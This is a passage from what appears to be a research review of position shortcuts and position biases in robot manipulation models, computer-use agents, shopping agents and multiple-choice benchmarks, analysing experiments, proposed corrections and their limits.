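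In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked. In a repeat with 250 trials, it succeeded in 249 with the direct pathway blocked and in 213 with the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway is usually enough when the object hasn't moved, because both lead the robot to the same place. Ordinary training therefore does little to weaken the model's reliance on the remembered place, and an ordinary test can't detect that reliance.

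Another experiment gave the two routes different instructions. In a task with orange juice, the image tokens received the normal instruction while the movement tokens received the instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper first closed where the second object had been during training. It never did so when the movement tokens received the normal instruction or none. This is good evidence that the direct route to the movement tokens links an object's name to a place.

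π0.5 can therefore locate many moved objects, but a remembered place often overrides this information. Zhou and colleagues had inferred from the arm's movements that such models do not locate objects during a task. For π0.5 that inference goes too far. It also differs in this respect from the CoinRun agent, which apparently didn't represent the coin at all.

The direct pathway is only one source of the habit. When both routes were blocked and no instruction reached the movement tokens, the gripper still first closed at one of the two habitual places in 160 of 200 trials. The scene alone seems enough to send the arm to a familiar place, though not always the one associated with the requested object.

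Blocking the direct pathway does not help every model. With the pathway blocked, π0 still closed the gripper where the object had been during training in 198 of 200 trials, and never closed it on the moved object. This fits the attention measurements, since removing an influence towards the old position helps little if the model has no good information about the new one.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

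Zhang and colleagues based a correction on this experiment, called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). π0.5 plans a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and changing them in ten small steps. At each step, the network predicts how the numbers should change, as a velocity v. The instruction affects the planned movements only through v.

PSG also calculates what the velocity would be without each pathway. The differences are the pathways' effects:

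v_g = v − v(grounding blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct blocked).

It then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where a sets how much to strengthen the grounding effect and b how much of the direct effect to remove. The researchers use a = 5 and b = 1. For the grounding effect, they block only the link from the object names to the main camera's image.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a movement. Let positive velocities point towards the moved object and negative velocities towards its old place. Suppose v is −1, but would be −1.3 without the grounding pathway and +0.2 without the direct one. Then v_g is 0.3 and v_d is −1.2. The corrected velocity is −1 + 5 × 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the arm moves towards the object.

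An earlier method, CAG, compares the model's prediction with one made without any instruction and amplifies the whole difference, which can strengthen the influence of the remembered location along with the useful information. With CAG, π0.5 reached for the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. When its gripper first closed somewhere else, it was usually on the butter, which stood where the soup used to be.

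In the Position test of the Object suite, π0.5 completed the task in 16.6% of trials without PSG and in 40.8% with it. The arm reached the moved object in 22.0% of trials without PSG and in 52.6% with it. PSG needed no further training and no information about where the objects were. With PSG, success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and success on LIBERO-Plus's Layout tasks fell from 85.8% to 82.5%. Planning each sequence also took about 50% longer.

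The researchers chose a and b using some of the tasks and starting positions that appear in these results. In trials where neither the task nor the starting position had been used for that choice, success doubled from 13.9% to 28.2%, a smaller improvement than in the full results.

PSG depends on what the model can already locate. With PSG, the arm reached for the milk 46 times out of 50, up from 0, but it still never reached the barbecue sauce. The name "BBQ sauce" drew little more attention to the sauce than other objects' names did, so PSG had hardly any useful signal to strengthen. PSG also barely improved π0.

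PSG also works less well over long distances. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects from the Goal suite to new places and left their old places empty. PSG brought the arm to every target that had moved less than 30 cm, but to only half of those that had moved further. For these distant targets, the researchers also tried pushing the arm in the object's true direction. The arm then reached the object in 81% of trials but completed the task in only 18%. Long distances evidently cause difficulties beyond choosing the right place.

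### Training on rearranged scenes

The other approach is to remove the coincidence from the training data, as Yu and colleagues did for document retrievers by spreading the evidence evenly. Singh and Kanjilal generated new robot demonstrations from LIBERO's human ones. They divided each demonstration into phases, such as approaching an object or placing it, and linked each phase to the object involved. They then moved and rotated the objects and adjusted the gripper's path so that it stayed the same relative to the object:

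new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose.

A pose is a position and an orientation. If a bowl moves 20 cm to the left without turning, for example, the part of the path where the robot grasps it also moves 20 cm left. The researchers replayed every new demonstration in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task. This gave 132,610 training demonstrations, almost none of which had the objects in their original places.

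They also added a list of object positions to the model's input. In their system, RageVLA, a separate vision component detects the objects and produces this list. The part that plans movements uses it together with information from the images and the instruction.

The next table compares success rates in the Position test, in percent. The first two rows come from Singh and Kanjilal, who took the π0.5 scores from LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard. The other three come from Zhang and colleagues, who did not test the Long suite. RSS is a method that retrains π0.5.

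| Model | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (leaderboard) | 17 | 38 | 20 | 8 |
| RageVLA | 94 | 36 | 53 | 51 |
| π0.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 17 | 33 | 45 | – |
| π0.5 with PSG | 41 | 41 | 52 | – |
| π0.5 with RSS | 55 | 30 | 53 | – |

RageVLA is far ahead in the Object suite, but no better than an unmodified π0.5 in the Goal suite. The Spatial scores for π0.5 differ between the two sets of results, so the sets aren't strictly comparable. Some tasks may also be unsuitable for measuring the shortcut. In 6 of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks, none of the ten methods that Zhang and colleagues tested ever succeeded, although several regularly grasped the right object.

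Singh and Kanjilal ran both models themselves in a test that moved the target increasing distances in the Object suite, which makes the comparison more direct. When the target moved 14 cm along one side of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 88% of trials and π0.5 in 60%. At 28 cm, the rates were 87% and 11%. When the target moved 28 cm in the other direction, RageVLA succeeded in 50% of trials and π0.5 in 7%.

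To check whether these scores came from memorising movements for very many arrangements, the researchers shuffled the positions in RageVLA's list of objects but left the camera images correct. RageVLA's success rate in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Its movements therefore depend strongly on the positions it receives, even where a memorised path would have worked.

Singh and Kanjilal did not test the rearranged demonstrations and the list of positions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Fei and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of data alone. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, and its success on Layout rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. However, those scenes varied in more than object position, and Layout includes tasks in which the target doesn't move.

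Another approach avoids learned movements almost entirely. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and corrects a robot program for each task. They report nearly full success on moved objects when ASPIRE uses its strongest language model. In one comparison, the two most successful language models took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

### When a general model picks up the wrong object

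Leading general-purpose models also fail at tasks that require them to move objects, but position shortcuts aren't necessarily the cause. *ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models in simulated buildings, where they chose from ready-made actions such as moving, opening and picking up. In the 30 "object relocation" tasks, the model had to find an object and carry it to a specified destination.

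The models achieved the required result in 3 to 33% of these tasks. Across all seven models, there were 116 attempts out of 210 in which the model never made a correct pickup. In 102 of those, it picked up a wrong object and did not correct the mistake.

These results show that choosing the right object is a major weakness, but they don't show that the models reach for a remembered position. Ran and colleagues didn't train the models with each object in a fixed position and then move it. A model may have picked up the wrong object because it misidentified that object or never found the right one.

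### What remains unshown outside simulation

In this group of studies, the evidence for scene and instruction shortcuts comes from simulated arms, as do the results for PSG and RageVLA. *Beyond Which* includes tests on a real arm, with 50 demonstrations and 20 trials for each of four tasks. In one task, the arm had to pick up a named block, and the blocks' positions varied between trials. The new model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%) and π0.5 in 17 (85%).

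That is encouraging, but the experiment didn't compare a usual place with a new one or report where the failed grasps went, so it can't show how often a real arm returns to a position from its training. People who record real demonstrations may also vary the objects' positions unintentionally, which could weaken the shortcut. If they always put an object back on the same mark, the object and its position will be as closely linked as in LIBERO.

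The remedies face different obstacles on real robots. PSG needs access to the model's internal attention and adds about a tenth of a second to each planning step, but it doesn't require the objects' locations. RageVLA's vision component was trained on exact labels from the simulator and relies on a known camera position. Singh and Kanjilal say a real robot would need a new source for both. Their method of making demonstrations also relies on the simulator to check that each altered movement still completes the task.

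## Screen locations in computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software for someone by looking at the screen and deciding where to click and what to type. Like a robot arm, it has to turn an image and an instruction into a movement to the right place. Items on a screen also tend to appear in the same places, as the search box does at the top of a web page, so an agent can come to rely on those positions.

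### From screenshot to click

*Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, describes how UI-TARS 1.5, a model that operates computers, produces a click. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "Click on the blue square". It divides the screenshot into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and turns each patch into a token. It then reads the tokens and the instruction and writes a command such as click(154,154), where the numbers are distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. It writes the coordinates one digit at a time, so a wrong first digit would move this click by at least 100 pixels and a wrong last digit by less than 10.

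Researchers call the task of finding the right element on a screen GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. Position can cause errors in this task in three ways. The agent may rely on a position shortcut and click where a control usually appears. It may favour a prominent region, such as the top row of a page, possibly because of its training data or architecture. Or it may find the right element but output the wrong coordinates.

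### App icons in a new place

The clearest sign that agents remember screen layouts comes from phone tasks. In *Hi-Agent*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on everyday Android tasks such as looking up the weather in Paris. The agents normally started from the home screen, but in one test they started from the list of all apps, where the same icons appear in different places. The success rate of DigiRL, an earlier agent trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 71.9% to 27.6%.

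More than 70% of the training episodes were searches, which usually begin by opening the Chrome browser. If Chrome's icon is always in the same spot on the home screen, tapping that spot earns the same reward as finding the icon. Wu and colleagues conclude that DigiRL had memorised coordinates. That is plausible, but the all-apps view also looks different, which may have confused the agent in other ways. The success rates alone don't show how many failed attempts began with a tap where Chrome used to be.

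The researchers' own agent, Hi-Agent, fell only from 87.9% to 83.2%. It uses one model to write the next step in words, such as "Click on the Chrome icon to open the browser", and another to find the element and tap it. Naming the icon first may make the agent less likely to tap a fixed place. However, the two agents were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the robustness comes from splitting the work between two models.

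### Zoomed and shuffled web pages

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents rely on remembered positions on web pages. The approach comes from robot training, where engineers vary the appearance of a simulated scene so that a robot won't depend on it. The researchers took 390 steps from archived web tasks and rendered each page in four variants: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with a new visual style and shuffled buttons.

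Each step had two instructions. A direct instruction named the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one described where it was, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The researchers tested three 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-VL and two models built from it, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1. The table gives the percentage of clicks that landed inside the target, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

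| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

Zooming out lowered every model's score by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues also saw models click where the target had been at the original scale, and they infer that the models had memorised positions. If a page shrinks to 70% of its size towards its top left corner, a button that was 1,000 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top is now 700 from the left and 420 from the top, so a click at the old coordinates misses it.

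The researchers don't report how often this happened, though. Zooming out also makes the target smaller. A button shrunk to 70% of its width and height has 49% of its original area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Smaller text probably isn't the main cause, because shrinking the text alone produced no significant loss in any comparison. Moving the page's contents without resizing them would show how much of the loss comes from position.

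Even a click at the target's old coordinates doesn't prove that a model is using a position shortcut. Those coordinates come from the researchers' unchanged page, and the target may have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data. To establish a shortcut, the researchers would need to know where the target appeared in that data.

Shuffling the buttons on a page tests more directly whether models rely on memory of button order, and the results give little support to that claim. Average accuracy fell by less than 3 points for every model and kind of instruction, and only one of 12 comparisons showed a significant loss. Some averages may hide larger effects, because the shuffle moved buttons and many targets may have stayed in place.

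On the shuffled pages, the flip rate, here the share of items that went from a hit to a miss or the reverse, was 14.9%. Of 4,680 paired results, 378 got worse and 320 got better, so the changes nearly cancelled out. On the zoomed pages, the flip rate was similar at 15.5%, but 485 results got worse and only 241 got better.

Flips can have causes other than a change of position. The shuffled pages also had a new style, and even the pages with smaller text had a flip rate of about 11%. In many of these cases, the model probably either clicked near the edge of a target or only slightly favored one element over another, so almost any change to the page could cause a flip.

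The largest drop in the study came from replacing direct instructions with relational ones, such as "above 'Email'". This lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points on the same pages, with no elements moved, because the models had trouble working out which element the instruction meant. UI-TARS-1.5 did better than Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but worse on relational ones, so its extra training on screens may have taught it to match names at the expense of spatial relations.

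Wang and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5 on about 25,000 examples from varied pages, but it still lost nearly 6 points when they zoomed out. Varied training data had helped document retrievers and robots much more, but this training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so the researchers leave open the possibility that training could solve the problem.

### "Left of" and "right of"

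An agent may also do better in one part of the screen without having memorised any particular page. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, built a benchmark of 994 paired questions. The questions in each pair use the same screenshot and reference element but ask for different targets, such as the icon to the left of a button and the icon to its right. A model that clicks the same icon both times gets one question right and one wrong.

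Jahin and Parvez tested 19 models, and 15 did better on "left of" than on "right of". The average difference was 16.9 points. This does not necessarily mean that the models usually chose the left icon over the right one. The table below shows the numbers of clicks implied by their reported rates, with all models combined and unusable answers counted in the last column.

| Instruction | On the target | On the opposite candidate | On neither |
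|---|---|---|---|
| "left of" | 314 | 9 | 1,026 |
| "right of" | 86 | 34 | 1,229 |

When the instruction was "right of", the models clicked the element on the left in only 34 of 1,349 attempts, far fewer than if they had always clicked the left element. When they hit one of the two elements, it was usually the correct one, so they did use the words "left" and "right". Most of the difference arose because they missed both elements more often when the target was on the right.

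Missing both candidates was also the main problem in the benchmark as a whole, occurring on 60 to 92% of attempts, depending on the relation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked inside the target on only 31% of items when the researchers queried it in May 2026. When they put numbered marks on the two candidates and asked for a number instead of a click, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%.

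Jahin and Parvez hypothesize that the models expect targets on the left because Western interfaces place many important controls there. But the three models in *GUI-Perturbed* did better on "right" than on "left", and one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also among the 19 models. The direction of the difference may therefore depend on the pages and how researchers choose the targets.

Researchers could test the explanation further by asking for the same element by name and placing it on either side of the screen. If the advantage comes from location, it should remain when the instruction no longer contains the word "left". They could also mirror the screenshots while keeping the text readable. If the elements on the left were easier to recognise, the advantage should move to the right with them.

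Neither test would show where the preference came from. To find that out, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on ordinary interfaces and another on mirrored ones, much as Yu and colleagues trained retrievers on evidence in different places. If common layouts cause the preference, the copy trained on mirrored interfaces should do better on the right side of the screen.

The benchmark's controls show that familiar layouts can raise a model's score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked in the right place on 6.5% of items when given a blank canvas instead of a screenshot, 14.8% when given a screenshot from a different item about the same relation, and 22.0% when given the right screenshot. About 70% of the benchmark's items use computer-generated screens with a fixed layout, with buttons along the top and a list on the left, so the right place to click is often the same on different screens.

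### The top row of a shop

A preference for certain screen regions matters more when the agent has several acceptable choices. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. An agent received a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. The experiment covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

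For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". Because the placement was random, a product's position did not indicate its quality. A consistent preference for one position must therefore come from the agent's response to position itself.

They estimated the effect of each place with a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score U. The score adds up the effects of the product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys product j is then

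P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k),

where the sum runs over all eight products. Adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds of purchase by exp(β) when the other scores stay the same.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row is 1.224, so moving a product there from the bottom row multiplies its odds of being bought by exp(1.224) ≈ 3.4. If the agent buys a product 10% of the time in the bottom row, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. Moving the product to the top row would raise the odds to 0.38 and the purchase probability to 0.38/1.38, or about 27%. The same move would raise a 10% probability to 24% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

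The preferred columns differed too. The next table shows the purchase probabilities, in percent, that the coefficients imply for eight identical products. If position had no effect, every figure would be 12.5.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
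| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

GPT-4.1 bought the product in the top left corner more than a third of the time, while Claude favoured the middle of the top row. A seller could use such a preference to charge more. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of about 113% for Claude and about 91% for GPT-4.1, but only 17% for Gemini.

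Allouah and colleagues then told the agents not to let a product's position influence them. In another version, they added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the chance that an agent would buy a product in the top row if it had a 10% chance of buying it in the bottom row. The figures for the original prompt differ slightly from those above because they come from a repeat of the experiment in September 2025.

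| Model | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 23% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 14% | 8% |

Telling the models to ignore position helped only a little. The researchers describe the change for Claude as not statistically significant, although the fall in its top-row coefficient is more than three times its standard error. For GPT-4.1, the change could easily be due to chance. Gemini's preference for the top row weakened, but its preference for the third column grew.

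Telling the agents about the user's priorities reduced the effect of position more, because it made them much more sensitive to price. An agent with a clear criterion may need a tie-breaker less often. The effect didn't disappear, however, and Gemini now slightly favoured the bottom row.

The experiment shows that the agents have a position bias, but not what causes it. The agents also had position preferences when they received the products as a text list, so the bias doesn't depend on reading a screenshot. They may have learned from human writing and behaviour that shops put better products first. Favouring the top row could be sensible in such a shop. The order in this experiment was random, but the prompt didn't include that information.

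These preferences also may not last. The developers have since replaced these models, and a preference can change even between versions of the same model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. The official release's top-row coefficient then nearly doubled, from 0.344 in August 2025 to 0.659 in September. Sellers or shop designers who adapted to one version could lose their advantage after an update.

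### The right element, the wrong coordinates

An agent can choose the right element and still click in the wrong place. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong clicks by what lies nearby. A click just outside the target is probably a problem of precision. A click on or near another icon suggests that the model confused that icon with the target, and a click far from any icon has no obvious explanation.

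ShowUI-2B, a small model for operating computers, clicked inside the target on 75.9% of the items in a standard benchmark. Another 8.6% of its clicks fell within a relative distance of 0.05 from the target, so more than a third of its misses were close. But 6.1% of all clicks were more than 0.30 away. Tao and colleagues also tested two models on unusual icons scattered over a desktop background, and many of the errors were again near misses.

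Neo and colleagues found a more regular error in UI-TARS 1.5. They showed the model images of a single coloured square on a plain grey background. Across the images, the square appeared in every cell of a 17 by 17 grid, in each of five colours. Each cell covered exactly one patch. The model clicked the correct cell in 413 of 1,445 images (28.6%) and the cell directly below it in 837 (57.9%).

Moving the target shows whether the agent is clicking at a consistent offset or at a remembered location. When the square moves, the click moves with it and still lands one cell too low. The agent is therefore following the target, and correcting the offset would fix most of its errors.

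To find out where the error arises, Neo and colleagues trained simple predictors, called probes, to read coordinates from the model's internal values. Around layer 14, a probe recovered the square's true position with an average error of less than 10 pixels. The model's confidence in the digits it would write rose sharply only in the last two layers, even when those digits were wrong. The model apparently represented the right location partway through but did not carry it correctly into its answer.

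The robot model π0.5 also failed to use information it had, but in its case a remembered place competed with that information. Neo and colleagues suggest that UI-TARS may have learned from real interfaces to click below the most noticeable part of an element. They haven't tested this explanation, and they leave open whether the error is learned or comes from the architecture.

The software around a model can also introduce errors. Jahin and Parvez found that commercial services often shrink a large screenshot before the model sees it, and the model then gives coordinates for the smaller image. Suppose a service halves a screenshot's width and height, and the target is at (2000, 1000) in the original. The model correctly answers (1000, 500), but if the agent's software doesn't double these numbers, the agent clicks halfway between the target and the top left corner.

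Every click would then shift towards the top left, which could look like a preference for that corner. In a test on another benchmark, 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed this coordinate correction. Before Jahin and Parvez corrected GPT-5's coordinates, the model clicked in nearly the same place for both opposite instructions in 41% of its failed pairs, as if it had ignored the wording. After the correction, this fell to 24%.

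They rescaled the coordinates for their main results, but any remaining scaling error would make targets on the right harder to hit than targets on the left, which could contribute to the advantage of "left of". Checking whether clicks on right-hand targets fall short by a constant proportion would help rule this out.

### When the page moves first

An agent can also choose the right element and write the right coordinates but still miss because the page changed before the click landed, an error called a stale click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied such failures with tasks in which the screen changes while the model works. In one task, a banner appears two seconds after the page loads and moves a button. In another, the agent has to click a drifting balloon.

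They call an action "stale" only if a newer screenshot was available before the agent committed to it, and "invalidated" if the screen changed after that commitment. They treat two other failures separately: the agent may never see the relevant change, or its action may arrive after a deadline. When a button moves, stale and invalidated clicks look the same because both land where the button was a moment earlier.

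An agent can click where a target used to be because its screenshot is out of date or because it relies on a position shortcut. Pausing the screen distinguishes the two causes. In the balloon task, an agent succeeded in every trial when the screen waited for its answer and in none when the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels per second. An agent that relied on a remembered position would miss a relocated target even on a paused screen. Researchers can also compare the click with the screenshot the model used, where a stale click would hit the target and a click caused by a position shortcut would miss it.

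The remedies also differ. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded with Qwen3.8-27B when the agent kept its original click, reran the model on a newer screenshot, or kept its chosen target and updated only the coordinates. Chen and Wang did not report a result for rerunning the model in the button task.

| Task | Keep the click | Run the model again | Update the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
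| Balloon, 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon, 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon, 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Banner moves a button | 0 | – | 100 |

Running the model again could turn a success into a failure, because the balloon kept moving during the extra seconds. Updating the coordinates took about a thousandth of a second. The method is less general than these scores suggest, since Chen and Wang wrote a specific update for each task. It also can't help when the change calls for a different action. In a trading task, for example, the signal switched to the opposite action, so the agent had to make a new decision.

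## Answer slots in multiple-choice questions

A wrong click can have many causes, such as an outdated screenshot or a rescaled image. A multiple-choice question removes most of them because the model only has to name one of a few options. Researchers can also move the right answer to any slot without changing the question. Still, a model's tendency to choose "A" has several possible explanations.

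### Slot, label and answer key

A model that chooses "A" more often than the other letters may be biased toward the first slot or toward the letter A itself. It may also be unbiased, if A is the right answer more often.

A question from *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) can illustrate the difference. The question is which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options are flashlights and batteries, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, and insect spray and jackets. Three hypothetical models all answer "A", the flashlights. One always picks the first option, another always picks the letter A, and the third knows the answer. The table shows what each would choose if a researcher rotated the options or reversed the letters.

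| Presentation | Prefers the first slot | Prefers the letter A | Knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, letters A to D | flashlights | flashlights | flashlights |
| Options rotated by one slot, letters A to D | insect spray | insect spray | flashlights |
| Original order, letters D to A | flashlights | insect spray | flashlights |

Rotation moves the last option to the front and the others down by one. It can reveal a preference for the first slot or for the letter A, but it can't show which one the model has, because the first slot is always labeled A. Reversing the letters separates the two preferences. An uneven answer key doesn't affect either test, since a model that goes by content picks the flashlights each time.

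Khan and colleagues gave this question to a small Qwen3 model in all four rotations. At full precision, the model chose the flashlights every time. When they simulated compressing it to 4 bits per weight, it chose slot A every time, so it was right only in the rotation that put the flashlights there. But when they averaged each option's probability over the four rotations, the flashlights came first, with 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up, so the compressed model still retained some information about the answer.

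A slot preference can raise or lower a score, depending on the answer key. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and picks the first slot for the rest. If the right answer is in the first slot in a share k of those other questions, the model's score is

0.6 + 0.4k.

If each of the four options is correct equally often, k is 0.25 and the score is 70%. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a far less even key in MMAU, a benchmark for models that process sound. A is correct in 38.3% of its four-option questions and D in only 12.6%. The model would score 75% there by falling back on A, while an equally knowledgeable model that fell back on D would score 65%.

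In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and deliberately put the right answers only in the slots that the model chose least. Its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

A model can also score low on one answer slot because of which questions have their answer there, and this can be mistaken for position bias. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models rate each option separately, so an option's position could not affect its rating. GPT-4.1 mini still scored low on questions whose answer was D, getting 77.4% right. This rose to 82.6% after Hanna and Feng excluded questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense in isolation. Such an option was the right answer in 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was at D.

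Language models may now be producing more uneven answer keys. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write multiple-choice questions, they put the right answer in certain slots more often than others. Asking for a balanced key reduced the imbalance, though less with smaller models. If developers train on such questions, the slot will partly predict the right answer, which is the condition for a position shortcut. The experiments below test models that are already trained and don't trace their slot preferences to training data, so "position bias" is the safer term for what the experiments measure.

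### Early findings

Researchers began measuring these effects on a large scale in 2023 and 2024. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes two influential explanations. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its leading choices and a preference for some position decides the answer. Zheng and colleagues attributed the bias more to the labels, arguing that models give some letters a higher probability whatever option they stand for. Removing the letters reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy. Telling models to avoid bias or asking them to reason step by step did not reliably remove it.

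Later evidence suggests that both labels and slots matter. When Jeong and colleagues removed the letters from MMLU questions, Claude 3 Haiku's choices became more even and its accuracy barely changed. Removing the letters and shuffling the options together cut accuracy from 67.6% to 23.8%. They take this drop as a sign that the model had relied on these cues. A scoring error seems more likely, because 23.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing and either change alone lowered accuracy by at most 3 points.

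*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) distinguishes between having an overall slot preference and changing answers when the options are reordered. A model whose answers never change with the order can't have an overall preference, but a model without one may still change its answers. For instance, on a test with four options, it might lean towards A on a quarter of the questions, and towards B, C and D on a quarter each.

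Ok and colleagues turned this into an exact formula. They ask each question in every rotation and count how often each letter is chosen. Let f be the resulting shares, FL the flip rate (here, the share of questions whose chosen option is not the same in every rotation) and g the letter shares among those flipping questions alone. Then

std(f) = FL × std(g),

where std is the standard deviation across letters. Questions with a stable answer add nothing, because their chosen option visits every letter once.

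In the earlier example, the 60% of questions that the model knows contribute 15 percentage points to each letter's share. The answers to the other 40% all go to A, giving it 55%. So std(f) is 0.17, the flip rate of 0.4 times the std(g) of 0.43. If the flipping answers were spread evenly over the letters, std(f) would be zero, even though the model would still change its answer on 40% of the questions.

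### Every right answer in one slot

Li and colleagues measured the overall effect directly in the same October 2026 study that supplied the multi-document results described earlier. They ran about 14,000 English MMLU questions four times, with every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). Each model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the position gaps in points.

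| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, 5 examples | Reasoning, 5 examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
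| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale significantly reduces position bias, but the trend is weak above the smallest model. That model is the worst, and its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the right answers moved from A to B. Qwen3-32B has the lowest average gap, slightly below those of DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. When reasoning with examples, GPT-5.2 has the largest gap of any model, at 8.1 points.

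The prompt often matters more than the model's size. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, while including worked examples sometimes widened it greatly. The examples might act as a small training set in which some letters are the correct answer too often. Li and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also suggest in their conclusion that an evenly balanced set of examples may make the bias worse. Changing only the letters of the correct answers in the examples would help settle the question.

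Their tests in other languages are harder to reconcile with the claim about scale. The next table shows the position gaps when the models reasoned without examples. Each non-English gap is based on 1,425 questions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
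| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, larger than the smallest model's. That is about 300 of the 1,425 questions, too many to be explained by chance. Qwen3-32B has the smallest average gap in English but a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. The direction of the script is unlikely to be the cause, since Qwen3-235B has a gap of only 1.3 points in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below 4 points in every language. Scale evidently helps, but a small gap in one language is little evidence of a small gap in another.

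### What a small gap can hide

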